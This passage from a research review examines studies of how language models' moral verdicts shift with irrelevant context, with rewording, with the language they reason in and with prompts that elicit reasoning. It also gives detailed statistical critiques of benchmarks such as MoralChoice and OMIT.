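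Most of the tests use MoralChoice, the collection that Sauter and Schirmer also used. In its clear-cut cases, one option is plainly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. In its ambiguous cases, both options break some moral rule. The models had to answer A or B without reasoning, and the researchers read the probability of each letter. A model's score is *k* / (*k* + *b*), where *k* is the probability of the option that keeps a given rule and *b* is the probability of the option that breaks it. The researchers averaged the score over both orders of the options.

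These are the average scores for the clear-cut cases:

| Model | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a shift of over 30%, comes from Llama 3.2 3B. Its score fell by 29.7 percentage points after an unpleasant text, which is 31% of its original score. But a neutral text lowered it by 20.5 points, so the unpleasant content added only about nine. The texts average 941 characters and the dilemmas are only a few sentences long, so the added length may have contributed as much to the drop as the emotional tone. Qwen3-4B gives clearer evidence of an emotional effect, because neutral texts didn't lower its score and unpleasant ones lowered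 it by 12 points. GPT-4.1's score barely changed.

The effects were smaller in ambiguous cases. Unpleasant texts lowered the score by 5.5 points in Qwen3-4B and by 1.0 to 2.4 points in the other models, relative to neutral texts. Images also had little influence. In the two models tested with images, an unpleasant image lowered the average score by at most 1.6 points relative to a neutral one.

The researchers also placed the texts before 250 disputes from "Am I the Asshole?" and asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. Qwen3-4B's probability of blaming the narrator alone was 48.5% with no added text, 22.1% after a neutral text and 12.4% after an unpleasant one. But the explanations' average scores for the moral values they invoked typically shifted by less than 2%, so they would have given readers little sign that a story about hairspray could change the verdict.

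### What reasoning removed

The researchers tested the effect of reasoning only in Qwen3-4B, on 50 clear-cut cases:

| Qwen3-4B | No added text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 88.0% |
| Reasoning on | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |

An unpleasant text lowered the score by 11.3 points compared with a neutral one when reasoning was off, and by 1.2 points when it was on. Reasoning removed about 90% of the effect.

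Compared with no text, however, the unpleasant texts increased rule-breaking by a similar proportion whether reasoning was on or off. The probability of breaking a rule rose from 4.5% to 12.0% with reasoning off (2.6 times) and from 0.6% to 1.8% with it on (2.9 times). On this measure, reasoning made rule-breaking rarer with or without the unpleasant texts but did not weaken their influence. The neutral texts are the better control, because they also put an irrelevant story in front of the dilemma. Compared with them, the unpleasant texts multiplied rule-breaking by 19 with reasoning off and by 2.8 with it on, which supports the view that reasoning reduced their influence. These ratios are fragile because the counts are so small. In a set of 50 cases, 4.5% is about two cases and 0.6% is about a third of one.

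Telling Qwen3-4B to ignore morally irrelevant context had a similar effect to letting it reason. With the instruction and no reasoning, the gap between neutral and unpleasant texts shrank from 12.7 points to 2.8 over the full set of clear-cut cases. The researchers conclude that such instructions do not help consistently, which is true of the four models together. The instruction barely narrowed the gap in Llama 3.2 3B and widened it slightly in Gemma. They tested reasoning only in Qwen3-4B, so we can't tell whether it would help a model that the instruction doesn't help.

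The clear-cut cases also can't show whether reasoning made the model less sensitive to relevant features, because a model that always picks the respectable option would score 100% in every column. The researchers did not test reasoning on ambiguous cases, where the right response to a relevant change is less obvious and a loss of sensitivity would be easier to see.

### An irrelevant experience used as a reason

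Even with reasoning on, Qwen3-4B sometimes connected the added story to the dilemma. In the published example, the story is about a roommate who does not value cleanliness. The model treated this bad experience as evidence about what the user would do, writing that it might influence the user's decision and that the user might be in a bad mood or have a negative attitude toward such situations.

This is less of a mistake than it appears, because the prompt asks "Which of the following would you do?" after a story about what has just happened to "you". A person's mood is relevant to predicting what they would do, though not to judging what they ought to do. The researchers also notice that the model was reasoning about what someone is likely to do. They suggest that stories in the training data may often use bad experiences to excuse bad behaviour, so that the likely continuation of a story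 differs from the ethical one. Changing "would" to "should" in the prompt would show how much of the effect comes from the wording of the question.

The result only partly fits the filter hypothesis. Reasoning made Qwen3-4B's verdicts depend less on the story, but in this example the model neither omitted nor dismissed the story. We can't infer from one example how often this happened, or whether the model chose differently in those cases.

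### Hardship stories and fixed rules

Two larger reasoning models behaved differently in a test with strict rules. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, wrote nine cases about loans, grade appeals and emergency triage. In one, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the lender should refuse. The researchers added either a vivid story of hardship or an unrelated passage of similar length, such as one about a botanical garden. They measured how much more often a model decided in the applicant's favour after the hardship story.

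DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hardship story in every chain of thought and explicitly rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rules. Its reasoning was about 9% longer with the hardship story than with the neutral passage. The filter hypothesis predicts this behaviour, but the standard prompt labelled the story as inadmissible and told the model to ignore it, so R1 may simply have been following instructions.

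The decisions can't show that reasoning helped, because there was no effect for it to remove. Across the eight models in the main experiment, the hardship story changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.4. For R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini together, the change was −1.4 points, with an interval from −9.3 to 6.5, based on 581 valid responses out of 720 attempts. Chun and Elkins count a shift of up to three points as negligible in practice, and this interval extends well beyond that in both directions, so it doesn't establish that the reasoning models were as steady as the others.

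The main models usually changed their decision when a changed fact required it, so they were not simply giving a fixed answer. In one example, the researchers raised the applicant's credit score from 672 to 700, which changed the correct decision. The models passed 82.2% of such checks overall and nearly all of them in the financial and medical cases. Most of the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on what counts as documentation.

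Removing the labels made little difference to the main models either. In the hardest version, the researchers deleted the rules against considering hardship and placed the story among the facts of the case, and the rate of favourable decisions rose by 2.4 points (interval −1.1 to 5.8). A fixed rule probably protects a model from an emotional story because it leaves little to judge, but the protection was not complete. In five further cases about immigration rules, the story raised the rate of favourable decisions by 6.1 points in one small model, Llama 3 8B (interval 3.2 to 8.7), but by only 0.8 points across all eight models. In a grade appeal that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the rise across models was 8.2 points, though the interval runs from −1.5 to 17.9. Moral dilemmas are more like this grade appeal than the loan, so the grade appeal would be a better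 case for testing reasoning.

### Retelling the same dispute

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes to how a dispute is told. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" and had a model rewrite each one in 11 ways. Three rewrites made small surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather. Two changed the viewpoint, retelling the post in neutral first-person language or in the third person. The other six added a persuasive cue, such as a claim that everyone the narrator talked to agrees with them. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that all preserved the central conflict.

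Four ordinary models then blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or asked for more information. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the one on the original post:

| Model | Surface edits | Changed viewpoint | Persuasive cue | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
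| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The researchers' conclusion that surface edits mostly fall within the noise holds on average but not for GPT-4.1, which changed its verdict after a surface edit at almost twice its noise-floor rate. Their method probably overstates the noise floor, so sensitivity to trivial details may be greater than these figures suggest, even for GPT-4.1.

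Viewpoint mattered much more. Verdicts changed 21.3% of the time when the post stayed in the first person and 27.3% when it moved to the third. But these rewrites also removed the Reddit vocabulary and replaced the question of whether the narrator was "the asshole" with whether they were "at fault". A person can be at fault for a small mistake without being an asshole, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct answers to a different question. The researchers also acknowledge that a retelling can subtly alter how deliberate an action seems.

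The persuasive cues are even harder to classify as irrelevant. In one post, a man ends by asking whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. His action was the same in both versions, but his refusal to doubt himself might be evidence of a dismissive attitude, which a judge who cares about character could reasonably count against him.

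### Asking for the explanation first

All those verdicts came before any explanation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a one-paragraph explanation first, on 100 unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed, about as many as when they moved the instructions into the system prompt. These averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|
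| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30% | 21% |

Asking for the explanation first changed more verdicts than moving the instructions did in three of the models, but in GPT-4.1 moving the instructions changed nearly twice as many.

The two changes also had opposite effects on how often the models blamed one party alone. The rate was 71.0% when the verdict came first, fell to 67.2% when the models explained first, and rose to 78.8% when the instructions were moved. Explaining first therefore seems to have had a more specific effect than just disturbing the prompt. Perhaps a model that has just described both sides is less likely to blame only one of them. This could make a verdict better or worse, depending on the dispute.

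The 22.8% measures how much the verdict depends on the order of the answer. These figures do not show whether explaining first makes a model less sensitive to the weather or the viewpoint. To test that, the researchers would have to present the original and rewritten versions of the same post under both prompts and compare the flip rates.

### Four reasoning models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then tested o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. They report an overall flip rate of 19.4%, compared with 12.4% for the ordinary models across all 11 rewrites. These two rates alone don't show that reasoning makes moral verdicts less stable.

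The two tests used different samples and, except for Claude, different models. R1 is the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, but o3-mini and QwQ-32B differ from GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B in much more than reasoning.

The sample matters at least as much. In the full collection, the ordinary models blamed only the other party in 55.6% of the original posts, and those verdicts were very stable. The researchers built the smaller sample of 1,200 texts so that GPT-4.1's verdicts were split equally among four options. This gave much more weight to verdicts that no one or everyone was to blame, which flipped about six times as often as verdicts that blamed only the other party. Any model would therefore look less stable on this sample, whether or not it used reasoning.

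It is also unclear how the paper calculated the 19.4%. Another table lists 168 flips for the reasoning models, which would imply about 866 comparisons, but four models judging 1,200 texts would produce several times that many.

An appendix contains a fairer comparison. Each reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart judged the same sample under three prompts: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt. The table shows how often all three prompts led to the same verdict:

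| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Same verdict under all three prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 67.8% → 69.2% | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 58.6% → 61.3% | +2.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B → QwQ-32B | 59.6% → 64.0% | +4.4 points |
| GPT-4.1 → o3-mini | 58.9% → 78.4% | +19.5 points |

All four reasoning models were more consistent than their counterparts, contrary to the impression left by the 19.4% figure. But the gain is large only for o3-mini, whose counterpart, GPT-4.1, is a poor match. In the two best-matched pairs, the gain is too small to distinguish from chance, because each difference has a margin of error of about four points if we treat the samples as independent.

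Missing answers weaken the DeepSeek result further. R1 gave usable answers under all three prompts for only 1,074 of the 1,200 texts, and most of its failures came when the prompt asked for the explanation first. If its verdicts on the other 126 texts had agreed across prompts only about 36% of the time, its advantage over DeepSeek-V3 would have disappeared. This is possible if those texts were harder than average.

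The small gain is also surprising because a reasoning model writes hundreds of words before it answers either prompt, whereas an ordinary model reasons briefly when it explains first and not at all when it gives its verdict first. If the lack of reasoning under one prompt were the main cause of the disagreement, reasoning under every prompt should have removed much of it. Claude's agreement barely changed, so most of its disagreement probably has another source, such as close cases where any change of prompt can change the verdict.

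### Why rechecking goes with disagreement

Close cases could also explain why the reasoning models' verdicts agreed across the three prompts only 37.9% of the time in cases where they always rechecked their conclusions, compared with 76.2% in cases where they never did. The researchers describe QwQ-32B, the least stable of the four reasoning models, as cycling through alternatives with "but wait" and not settling on a consistent moral conclusion.

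An invented example shows how hard cases could produce the whole gap. Suppose the three prompts lead to the same verdict in 30% of hard cases and 85% of easy ones, whether or not the model rechecks. Suppose also that 86% of the scenarios it always rechecks are hard, compared with 16% of those it never rechecks. The verdicts would then agree in about 38% of the scenarios it always rechecks and 76% of those it never rechecks, even though rechecking has no effect on any verdict.

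Van Nuenen and Sachdeva favour this kind of explanation. They report that when one model rechecked its conclusion in a scenario, other models did so in the same scenario 85.2% of the time, which they take as a sign that the scenario triggers the rechecking. The strength of this evidence depends on how common rechecking was overall, and the paper gives two figures for that. If 45.8% of the chains of thought contained rechecking, the figure in the main text, the overlap is far greater than chance would produce. If 85.6% did, the figure in an appendix table, the overlap is about what we would expect if the models rechecked independently.

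Other results still point to hard cases as the cause. Different models reached the same verdict only 24.6% of the time in scenarios with a lot of rechecking, compared with 81.7% in those with little. Rechecking could also cause this if it made every model's verdict more random. The ordinary models judged the same texts under the same prompts without long reasoning, so if they were also unstable in the scenarios that the reasoning models rechecked, the scenarios would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also keep the difficulty of the case fixed by sampling many chains of thought for a single prompt and comparing those that recheck with those that don't.

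The models also differed in the quality of their rechecking. The researchers rated rechecking as strong if the model engaged with an objection that could have changed its conclusion. Half of Claude's chains of thought contained strong rechecking, compared with 21.5% of R1's and 14.0% of QwQ-32B's. QwQ-32B rechecked about as often as the others overall, so the frequency of phrases such as "but wait" is a poor guide to how carefully a model reconsiders. Three models are too few to show whether strong rechecking makes verdicts more stable.

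### The language of the reasoning

Reasoning can also introduce an irrelevant influence that a direct answer doesn't have, which is the language the model reasons in. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* varied this language separately from the language of the dilemma, using 847 English disputes from Reddit and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection. Each dilemma appeared in English and in Chinese, and the models had to reason about each version in each language.

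In one dispute the paper describes, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it reasoned in English and sided with them when it reasoned in Chinese, regardless of which language the story was in.

Across nine reasoning models, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points on the English disputes, and changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by 3.5 points. The average shifts were almost the same on the Chinese dilemmas, at 6.9 and 3.3 points.

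On the English disputes, changing the language of the reasoning flipped about as many individual verdicts as changing the language of the dilemma. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the language of the dilemma flipped more verdicts in seven of the nine models. The language of the reasoning can still have the larger effect on the share of blame verdicts, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose each change flips 20 verdicts out of 100. If changing the language of the reasoning turns 15 from blame to no blame and five the other way, the share falls by ten points. If changing the language of the dilemma turns 12 from blame to no blame and eight the other way, the share falls by only four. In the study's statistical model, only the language of the reasoning shifted verdicts in a consistent direction.

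The average is also strongly affected by one model. Baidu's Ernie-4.5-21B shifted by more than 20 points when the language of its reasoning changed, while Claude Sonnet 4 shifted by less than three. Without Ernie, the average for the English disputes would be at most about 5.6 points instead of 7.2.

The researchers also changed more than the language. To get Chinese reasoning, they told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese, which may also have prompted it to imitate a Chinese person's views. The Chinese reasoning was also shorter, and shorter reasoning was associated with more lenient verdicts. When the researchers controlled for style, the effects shrank by 12% to 33%.

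Some models also ignored the instruction about which language to reason in. When told to switch languages, the models almost always reasoned in Chinese about English texts, but how often they reasoned in English about Chinese texts ranged from 0% to 97%. Among the models that complied, the language of the reasoning still changed the share of blame on the Chinese dilemmas 1.6 times as much as the language of the dilemma did.

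Fragile cases also contribute to the differences in verdicts between the all-English and all-Chinese versions. Where the verdicts differed, changing either language alone would also flip the verdict in 50% of the English disputes and 41% of the Chinese dilemmas.

The study suggests adding a condition in which models give only a decision, without reasoning, but doesn't include one. Without that condition, we can't tell whether reasoning in a fixed language would make a model more or less sensitive to the language of the dilemma. If a model always reasoned in English, its verdicts on English and Chinese versions of a story might become more similar, but they might also shift towards whatever standards it tends to apply in English.

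## Do prompts that ask for moral principles first reduce the preference for inaction?

Most models favoured inaction less when they reasoned before answering. Asking for a moral principle first reduced this preference about as much as asking for step-by-step reasoning, except in one small model, where it made the preference much stronger. Both prompts also made models more likely to intervene whatever the outcome. The main evidence comes from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on OMIT, a set of 218 paired dilemmas.

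Trolley cases can't measure a preference for inaction, because refusing to kill and doing nothing are the same answer in both the lever and the footbridge case. *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* explains that such cases can't separate respect for a moral rule from a general reluctance to act. Separating them requires a second version of the case, in which doing nothing leads to the opposite outcome.

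### One deer, two questions

In Lee and colleagues' example, a driver has hit a deer, leaving it badly injured and suffering on the road. A friend in the car knows how to euthanise it. In the *action frame*, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the *omission frame*, the friend is about to euthanise the deer without waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether the driver will stop them.

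| Action frame | Omission frame | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It dies quickly in both | Consistent |
| No | Yes | It goes on suffering in both | Consistent |
| No | No | It suffers in the first and dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | It dies in the first and suffers in the second | Action bias |

Every pair of answers falls into one of three classes, so three rates describe a model's results:

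omission bias rate = (pairs answered no, no) / (all pairs)

action bias rate = (pairs answered yes, yes) / (all pairs)

consistency rate = (pairs answered yes, no or no, yes) / (all pairs)

The three rates sum to one. A model that answered at random would score 25%, 25% and 50%, so a consistency rate of 50% is no better than chance.

The test doesn't require anyone to know whether the deer should die. But it covers only half of what selectivity measures, because it never changes a relevant fact. A model would be consistent even if it favoured euthanasia for every deer, including one with a scratch.

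Whether the default matters also depends on the principle. If only the deer's suffering matters, the right outcome is the same in both frames. But someone might believe that it is wrong to order a killing and also wrong to interfere with another person's reasonable decision. That person would follow both principles by answering no in both frames. Lee and colleagues classify this pair of answers as biased, though they add that their measure does not imply that acting is better than not acting.

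### Inaction or the word "no"

Lee and colleagues adapted the paired test from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models with people. That paper's first study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and the other nine set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

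404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. When it required action, they chose it about half the time. People chose it about half the time in either case. Cheung and colleagues also found the models more altruistic than people, so the models' figures probably reflect both altruism and a preference for inaction. These tendencies would reinforce each other when the altruistic option meant carrying on as before and oppose each other when it required action.

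A second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and a separate tendency in most of the models to answer "no". 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate needs help. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. 404 Media reports that the average difference between the two ways of asking was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the models.

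To tell the two biases apart, a researcher has to vary the default and the question separately. These are the answers that three invented models would give about the deer:

| What the friend is doing | Question | Avoids acting | Always says no | Favours euthanasia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Will you tell your friend to go ahead? | No | No | Yes |
| Waiting | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Yes | No | No |
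| About to act | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| About to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes |

OMIT uses only the kinds of question in the first and third rows, where a model that avoids acting and a model that always says no give identical answers, so its omission bias rate measures both tendencies. OMIT's prompts also print "no" last, which *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (Huang, 2026) argues can add to the bias towards "no". Thinking greatly reduced this bias in one Claude model in Huang's tests, so a prompt that elicits reasoning could lower OMIT's omission bias rate without changing the model's attitude to inaction.

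A preference for leaving existing plans alone could have the same effect. *CogBias* (2026) notes that psychologists have separated omission bias from status quo bias, the preference for the current state of affairs. Some OMIT scenarios involve a plan already in motion, such as a scheduled bank transfer that repays a debt to a relative. A model that declines to cancel the transfer may be avoiding action or favoring the existing plan.

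In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases. According to Dolan, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both, but the version without chatbot training and a third version, trained on data from psychology experiments, had neither. Chatbot training is therefore a likely cause, though this comparison covers only one family of models.

### How OMIT selects its cases

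Lee and colleagues started with 680 dilemmas in which neither option is clearly right, taken from MoralChoice, the collection Sauter and Schirmer also used. GPT-5 rewrote them in two frames, which left 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1-mini then answered each pair as five personas, each following one moral theory: utilitarianism, Kantian deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics (which stresses the needs of people who depend on one another) or contractualism (which asks what everyone affected could reasonably accept). The researchers kept only the 218 pairs for which at least one persona consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite.

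When the models answered these pairs directly, omission bias ranged from 6.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% in Gemma 3 12B. It was lower in the larger model of each family. In Llama 3.1, for example, it was 49.1% in the 8-billion-parameter version and 11.0% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Five additional models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 6.0% and 25.2%.

A model can have a low omission bias rate and still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low rate but also the highest action bias, 22.7%, so only 71.0% of its pairs were consistent. Llama 3.1 70B had more omission bias, but 84.4% of its pairs were consistent.

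Selecting the pairs raises the rate of omission bias. The eight models averaged about 30% on the chosen pairs, 17% on a random sample of all 657 and 12% on a sample of the pairs that the filter rejected. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter finds the cases they want, but it also means that 30% is not an estimate for moral dilemmas in general. The personas disagree most on close cases, where a slight influence from the wording can decide the answer.

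The filter also depends on how well one small model imitates five moral theories. If GPT-4.1-mini gets contractualism wrong, it may create a disagreement that real contractualists would not recognise, or hide one that they would. The filter discards any case in which all five personas answer no twice, although such a case might produce especially strong omission bias in other models.

### Four prompts

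The researchers compared direct answers with four prompts that made the eight models write something first. The model saw only one frame at a time. The figures below are averages over the eight models:

| Prompt | What the model writes before its final answer | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nothing | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Step by step | Free reasoning | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
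| Consider the opposite | A tentative answer, then the best case against it | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reverse | A tentative answer, then a judgment of the case with the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| Principle first | A general principle in one sentence, then its application | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

The principle-first prompt tells the model to ignore the yes-or-no question at first and state a moral principle. The principle must not contain "yes", "no", or the verb in the question, which should make it harder for the model to restate an answer as a principle.

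The principle-first prompt lowered omission bias in six of the eight models, and step-by-step reasoning lowered it in all eight. The two prompts that required a tentative answer increased it on average. Asking models to imagine the reversed case had the largest effect, raising omission bias in Gemini 2.0 Flash from 6.3% to 68.3%.

The principle-first prompt did worse on average than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, largely because it raised omission bias from 49.1% to 89.6% in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the other seven models, omission bias fell from 27.3% to 10.9% with the principle-first prompt and to 10.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Consistency in those models rose from 66.3% to 76.4% with the principle-first prompt and to 74.2% with step-by-step reasoning, so asking for a principle may have had a slight advantage.

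The failure in Llama 3.1 8B may have come mostly from the answer template rather than from asking for principles. The model answered no to nearly everything under the two prompts that ended with "Answer 1: yes|no". This template is unusual, and a small model may have handled it badly. The other two prompts gave the possible answers on separate lines, and the model's omission bias under them was 38.1% and 43.3%. Running the principle-first prompt with the separate-line template would show whether the template caused the failure.

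### Where the omissions went

A fall in omission bias is an improvement only if the pairs become consistent. With step-by-step reasoning, average omission bias fell by 16 percentage points, while action bias and consistency each rose by eight. The two biases ended up almost equal, so on average the models no longer leaned towards inaction. But 28% of pairs were still inconsistent, down from 36%.

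In Llama 3.1 70B, consistency fell:

| Llama 3.1 70B | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Step by step | 8.7% | 16.5% | 74.8% |
| Principle first | 1.4% | 19.4% | 79.2% |

Lee and colleagues warn against concluding from the first column alone that asking for a principle nearly eliminated this model's bias, but their significance tests cover only reductions in omission bias.

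Consistency can also rise even if a model's answers don't depend on the scenario. A model that answers no at random 70% of the time will answer no twice in 49% of pairs and yes twice in 9%. In the other 42%, it will give opposite answers, which count as consistent. If a prompt lowers its rate of no answers to 50%, its consistency will rise to 50%. That eight-point rise matches the average gain across the eight models, from 63.7% to 71.7%. Such random answers couldn't produce averages that high. But Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B were consistent in only 44.0% and 45.9% of pairs when they answered directly, so some of the improvement could have come from a weaker bias toward answering no.

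Some pairs that had been consistent also became inconsistent with reasoning. Lee and colleagues traced 517 pairs in which a model had said no twice when answering directly. With step-by-step reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to yes twice. The 270 alone would have raised consistency by about 16 percentage points, twice the actual increase. The published rates imply that at least 100 of the roughly 1,100 initially consistent pairs became inconsistent. Some of these might also have changed if the researchers had repeated the original prompt, so measuring how often that happens would help to show how many changed because of reasoning.

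### Does the principle make the difference?

Lee and colleagues suggest that models do better when they form a moral view before answering yes or no. When uncertain, a model may first answer no and then use its reasoning to justify it. This would explain why the prompts that asked for a tentative answer did so badly.

The published example fits the explanation. A doctor's colleague is illegally giving vital medicine to poor patients for free. In one frame the doctor must decide whether to report the colleague, and in the other whether to withdraw a report already in progress. Llama 3.1 70B said no in both frames when answering directly. When it reasoned step by step, it weighed the patients' need against the law in each frame, then declined to report the colleague and chose to withdraw the report, so the patients kept getting the medicine in both.

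The evidence across cases is weaker. The researchers searched the step-by-step reasoning for moral principles, counting both named ones, such as justice, and general talk of duties or ethical rules:

| What happened to a pair answered no, no | Pairs | Share with a principle in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Became consistent | 270 | 60.7% |
| Stayed no, no | 174 | 44.8% |
| Became yes, yes | 73 | 61.6% |

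Principles were more common when the model changed its answers, but equally common in changes to action bias and changes to consistency. Among the pairs that moved away from two noes, 78% became consistent when the reasoning mentioned a principle and 79% when it did not. Mentioning a principle was therefore associated with a weaker preference for inaction, but the new answers were no more likely to be consistent.

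This may be because the model can state a principle in each answer without using the same one both times. It answers each frame in a separate conversation, so it could cite mercy when asked whether to have the deer euthanised and respect for life when asked whether to stop the friend, and say yes both times. The principle-first prompt also allows this. Comparing the two stated principles in each pair would show how often it happens.

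The order of the steps also needs a separate test. The two prompts that raised omission bias asked for a tentative answer, but they also asked the model to argue against itself or imagine another case, so the tentative answer may not be the only cause. A prompt that asked for a principle, then a tentative answer, then an objection would show whether committing to an answer early increases the bias.

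### Agreement with people's judgments

Most earlier work on guided moral reasoning measured how often a model's answer matches a human label, rather than the model's preference for inaction. MoralCoT, a 2022 method, had a model consider the purpose of a rule and who would gain or lose if someone broke it, and then judge whether breaking it was acceptable.

Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Do a Thought Experiment*, had Google's Flan-PaLM 540B work through a thought experiment in five steps: pose questions about how the case might have been different, answer them, summarise what the answers implied, choose the best of several summaries, and give a verdict. They tested the model on short scenarios labelled by ordinary American moral standards, such as driving very fast on a racetrack or in the suburbs. Each question paired two scenarios and had four possible answers. The model was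 right 57.1% of the time when it answered directly, 53.2% when it reasoned step by step and 66.2% when it used the thought experiments.

The advantage over ordinary reasoning mostly disappeared when the researchers added five worked examples to the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning then scored 75.3% and thought experiments 72.7%. With a majority vote over five answers, the scores were 78.6% and 80.5%. The thought experiments also used far more text and several rounds of sampling, so their gain without examples may not come from the questions themselves. The study covered one model and one task.

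These prompts have the model imagine changes to the case, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether its verdict would change correctly if the case were actually changed. One scenario says only that the narrator cut many children's hair, and the model asked whether there was a good reason and whether the children were happy with the result. A direct test would add each answer to the scenario and ask for a new verdict. In OMIT, imagining a changed case made answers much less consistent, though that prompt asked for a tentative answer first and the models were different.

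*Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) compared direct answers, free reasoning and structured prompts in 12 open models on four sets of labelled cases. Some of the structured prompts combined a list of values with an ethical theory, and others laid out a method, such as deriving the answer from first principles. Smaller models improved the most. Across prompts, the largest improvements came from first-principles reasoning and from combining care ethics with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values.

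In their main example, the model sees the action "Rejecting a job offer at the last minute" and the value "Right to work", and must answer "support" or "oppose". Llama 3.1 8B answered "oppose" both directly and after free reasoning, because a late rejection lets the employer down. The structured prompts led it to "support", which matches the human label. This shows that the model had become better at judging the action by the stated value, but someone could accept that answer and still think that backing out late is wrong.

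Matching labels is different from staying consistent across frames. A model that always opposed euthanasia would be fully consistent in the deer case even if most people disagreed with it. A model that always said no would match every label in a test where "no" was always correct, but it would show omission bias on every pair in OMIT. OMIT has no labels for the right outcome, so its results don't show whether reasoning brought the models' verdicts closer to people's. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, asking models to explain before judging Reddit disputes changed many verdicts, but that alone doesn't show that the verdicts matched labels better or became more consistent.

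### Accuracy and small edits

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 kinds of prompt, including thought experiments, first principles and explicit values, affect accuracy and stability in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model. The stability test used 200 small edits to labelled scenarios, and only half of the edits should change the correct answer.

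Short prompts generally did best. On the original scenarios, GPT-4.1 reached 96% accuracy when it first listed a few criteria and then decided. Long procedures such as the five-step thought experiment often used thousands of tokens per case and were less accurate. In the stability test, Gemini lost the least accuracy, about two percentage points, with the prompt about explicit values. Claude lost about four points with the first-principles prompt, and DeepSeek lost about five whether or not the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. If accuracy was calculated over all 200 edits, two points is about four cases, so the ranking of the better prompts is uncertain.

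The loss of accuracy is also an ambiguous measure of stability. Claude gained nine points on the edited cases with a prompt that had it criticise and correct its own answer, and the researchers attribute this gain to its poor results on the original cases. The score also combines both kinds of edit, so a model that never changes its verdict and one that always does would each get half of the edited cases right if they had judged every original case correctly. Reporting the two kinds separately would show whether a prompt about principles makes a model respond to the facts that matter or just more reluctant to change its verdict.

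## Does the written reasoning produce the verdict or justify one already reached?

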